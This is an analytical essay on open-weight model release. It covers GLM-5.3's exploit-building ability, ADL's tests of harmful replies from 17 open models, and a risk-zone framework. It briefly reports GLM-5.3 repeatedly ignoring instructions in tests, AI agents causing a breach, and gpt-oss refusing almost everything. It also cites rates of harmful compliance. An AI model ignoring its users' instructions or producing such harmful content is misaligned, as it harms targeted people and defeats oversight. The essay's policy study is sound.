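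Outside tests of GLM-5.3's abilities largely agreed with Z.ai's own. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. A gap of six could easily be chance. In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

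The later tests mainly added information about the safeguards. Z.ai had measured a similar jump in the model's hacking ability before it published anything, so the tests don't suggest that it overlooked or hid this ability.

Blanco cites Lambert's observation on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This counts against predictions of an immediate and obvious wave of attacks, but it is weak evidence against quieter misuse, because only 39 days had passed, investigations are slow, and attackers have strong reasons to hide their tools.

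### Three different failures

When outsiders find a danger in published weights, the testers may have missed it, the developer may have failed to fix it, or the developer may have known about it and published anyway. Recruiting more testers helps only in the first case.

Z.ai did detect GLM-5.3's hacking ability, and delayed the weights because of it.

CAISI had already described the previous model's safeguards and security as "mixed" in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, so Z.ai had a reason to examine them closely five weeks before it announced GLM-5.3. Finding the weakness should not have taken many testers. If a technique works 64% of the time, the bottom of Anthropic's range, three independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Perhaps none of the partners tried such techniques, or they did and Z.ai could not fix the problem in two weeks. Outsiders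 would need the partners' results to know which.

Z.ai knew about both the model's ability and the loss of control when it decided to publish, since its announcement acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Publication wasn't necessarily a mistake, because a developer can know about a danger and reasonably judge that the benefits are greater. But if that judgement was wrong, more thorough testing would probably not have prevented the harm. Z.ai would have needed a limit it had committed to beforehand, or someone else with the power to stop the release.

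### Tests for antisemitic and dangerous output

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, studied harms closer to toxicity. For *The Safety Divide*, researchers tested 17 open-weight models without fine-tuning them, including Google's Gemma-3, Microsoft's Phi-4, Meta's Llama 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They wrote ten prompts of the kind a malicious user without technical skills might try and sent each one to every model ten times, producing 170 replies per prompt and 1,700 in total.

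The models produced harmful content in 68% of replies to a request for information about untraceable guns and silencers, 44% of replies to a request for the addresses of synagogues in an Ohio city and the nearest gun shops, and 14% of replies to a request for Holocaust denial material. None of the models refused a prompt based on an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

These rates depend heavily on the scoring. The researchers searched replies for harmful keywords, including "weapon", "racist" and "discriminate", so a reply that condemned a racist stereotype could count against the model. ADL says people also reviewed replies, but accepts that some may be misclassified. Most of the synagogue addresses were wrong, so the 44% is better evidence that the models complied than that their answers would have been useful.

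ADL also combined refusals, evasions and harmful content into a "guardrail score" out of 100. Phi-4 scored 84 and Gemma-3 scored 57. The smaller gpt-oss model scored 99, largely because it refused almost everything, and ADL left it out of most results. Closed models did not always do better. GPT-4o scored 94 and produced no harmful content, but the newer GPT-5 scored 75, with harmful content in 26% of its replies. ADL suggests this may be partly because OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give safe partial answers where GPT-4o would have refused.

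The 14% figure for Holocaust denial represents about 24 replies. A model's replies to the same prompt tend to be alike, so all 24 could have come from three of the 17 models. The figure therefore does not show that each model had a 14% chance of producing such material. ADL calls the study exploratory and says it used too few models, prompts and repetitions to represent the wider problem.

Even so, the failures were common enough for a very small group of early testers to find. If a model gave a harmful reply to the synagogue request 44% of the time, five attempts would have a 94% chance of revealing it. Thinking of the request is harder. Lists of synagogues and gun shops are each harmless alone, so a tester who had never worried about an attack on a synagogue might not think to ask for both, though someone who works on the security of Jewish institutions probably would.

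ADL's results don't show why the developers didn't prevent these replies before release. They may never have tried these prompts, may have tried and failed to fix the replies, or may have considered the replies acceptable. ADL recommends that developers explain how their models should handle hateful content, which would at least let outsiders tell whether a reply was a mistake or followed the developer's policy.

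### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposed more general rules for how developers should make these decisions when an open-weight model's abilities in dangerous fields approach or match the best available. Five of the paper's eight contributors work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and three work for Z.ai.

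They sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after people modify the model or remove its safeguards | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra protective measures | Restrict or stage the release, for example by admitting only vetted researchers or offering an API while deciding about the weights |
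| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a "red line" for a severe harm | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

A developer chooses a zone by considering where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge a model's ability by what a well-resourced group could make it do by fine-tuning the weights, and they consider adversarial fine-tuning a necessary test before an open release. An open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw published weights. The developer should retest the affected parts after any material change to the training or the form of release.

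Tse and colleagues also distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary users relying on published tricks to groups with resources comparable to the developer's. Ordinary users can download models that skilled groups have altered, so testing only whether an ordinary user could remove the safeguards would understate what ordinary users will be able to use.

The framework recommends an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each consideration. This is realistic, since nobody can reliably measure how well a society could withstand a wave of cyberattacks. But two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and an outsider would struggle to show that either was wrong.

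The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures that make a yellow risk tolerable stop working once the weights are published. A developer can keep a model in this zone while it holds the weights, but publishing them in full makes sense only if the remaining risk is green. If a model is tolerable only because the developer blocks suspicious accounts, two weeks without incident while those blocks are in place would be very weak evidence of what will happen without them.

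Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. They write that vetted partners evaluated the model first, broader access followed, and Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its evaluations and preparations. Their source is a statement Z.ai made on 14 August, two weeks before the weights came out, so it can show what Z.ai planned but not whether the evaluations took place as planned or what they found. The framework also doesn't specify which zone GLM-5.3 was in on 14 August or on 28 August. The example illustrates the recommended order of steps but doesn't show what evidence justified publishing the weights.

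The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over AI. A model could give customers demeaning answers without coming close to any of them, so a model rated green could still be abusive. A developer that cares about toxicity needs a separate standard for it.

### The case for publishing anyway

Publishing the weights lets people examine a model without the developer's permission. Tse and colleagues argue that outsiders can then compare the developer's claims with the model's behaviour, and that red teams can attack the model with the same tools that real adversaries use. Researchers can also study the model's internal workings.

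However, some outside scrutiny is possible before publication. Moonshot AI released the Chinese model Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Two government institutes, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI, jointly assessed its hacking abilities. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), describes the weights as still to come. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 with their safeguards off. Such a result is much more useful to a developer before publication, when it can still change the decision to publish the weights.

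Defenders also benefit from having their own copy of a model. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after safeguards prevented leading American models from helping. A company can run an open-weight model on code it isn't allowed to share. Restricted access can also help selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues say that participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

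The remaining argument is that publishing weights adds little risk, as Thinking Machines concluded about Inkling. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, ranks GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model for hacking but places it six to seven months behind the best closed models. If criminals can already get similar help elsewhere, withholding one model won't achieve much. A commentary in Lawfare goes further, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urging governments to focus on strengthening their defences.

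### The case against publishing

Marginal risk looks larger if we compare GLM-5.3 with the best open-weight model already available. That is the relevant comparison for an attacker who wants to avoid a closed model's refusals and monitoring. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, substantially higher than Kimi K3's 32.2%.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe makes this case about the previous model. Saxe expects criminals to manage teams of hacking agents that break into networks and spread through them with little supervision. The criminals could run these agents on private copies of the model, where no AI company would see the activity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar warning three days after Z.ai's announcement. His warning could still be right even though OpenAI competes with Z.ai and its own agents had caused the Hugging Face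 breach a few weeks earlier.

Opponents of publication can also accept that equally capable open models will arrive soon and still ask for a delay. On 18 August, Z.ai's register listed 2,383 of its 2,436 findings as still under embargo, meaning that the details were not yet public. Some of these flaws may already have been repaired, but anyone who downloaded the model ten days later could start searching for the rest. A few more months might have allowed many more repairs. The advantage that defenders get from closed models may also be shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose July estimate was four to seven months, had measured a gap of six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

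Lambert, who welcomed GLM-5.3, doubts that one company's precautions can do much, because another developer will publish a similar model if Z.ai doesn't. Lambert wants governments or industry groups to organise preparations across all software. A delay would be most useful if defenders used it for such preparations.

For toxicity, withholding one more model for a few months would protect few people from deliberate abuse, because abusive text is already easy to produce. Accidental harm is a better reason to wait. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on one open model, its biases spread to all of them, and a correction reaches users only if each product's developer installs it. If early testers report a fault, the model's developer can fix it once, before anyone builds on the weights.
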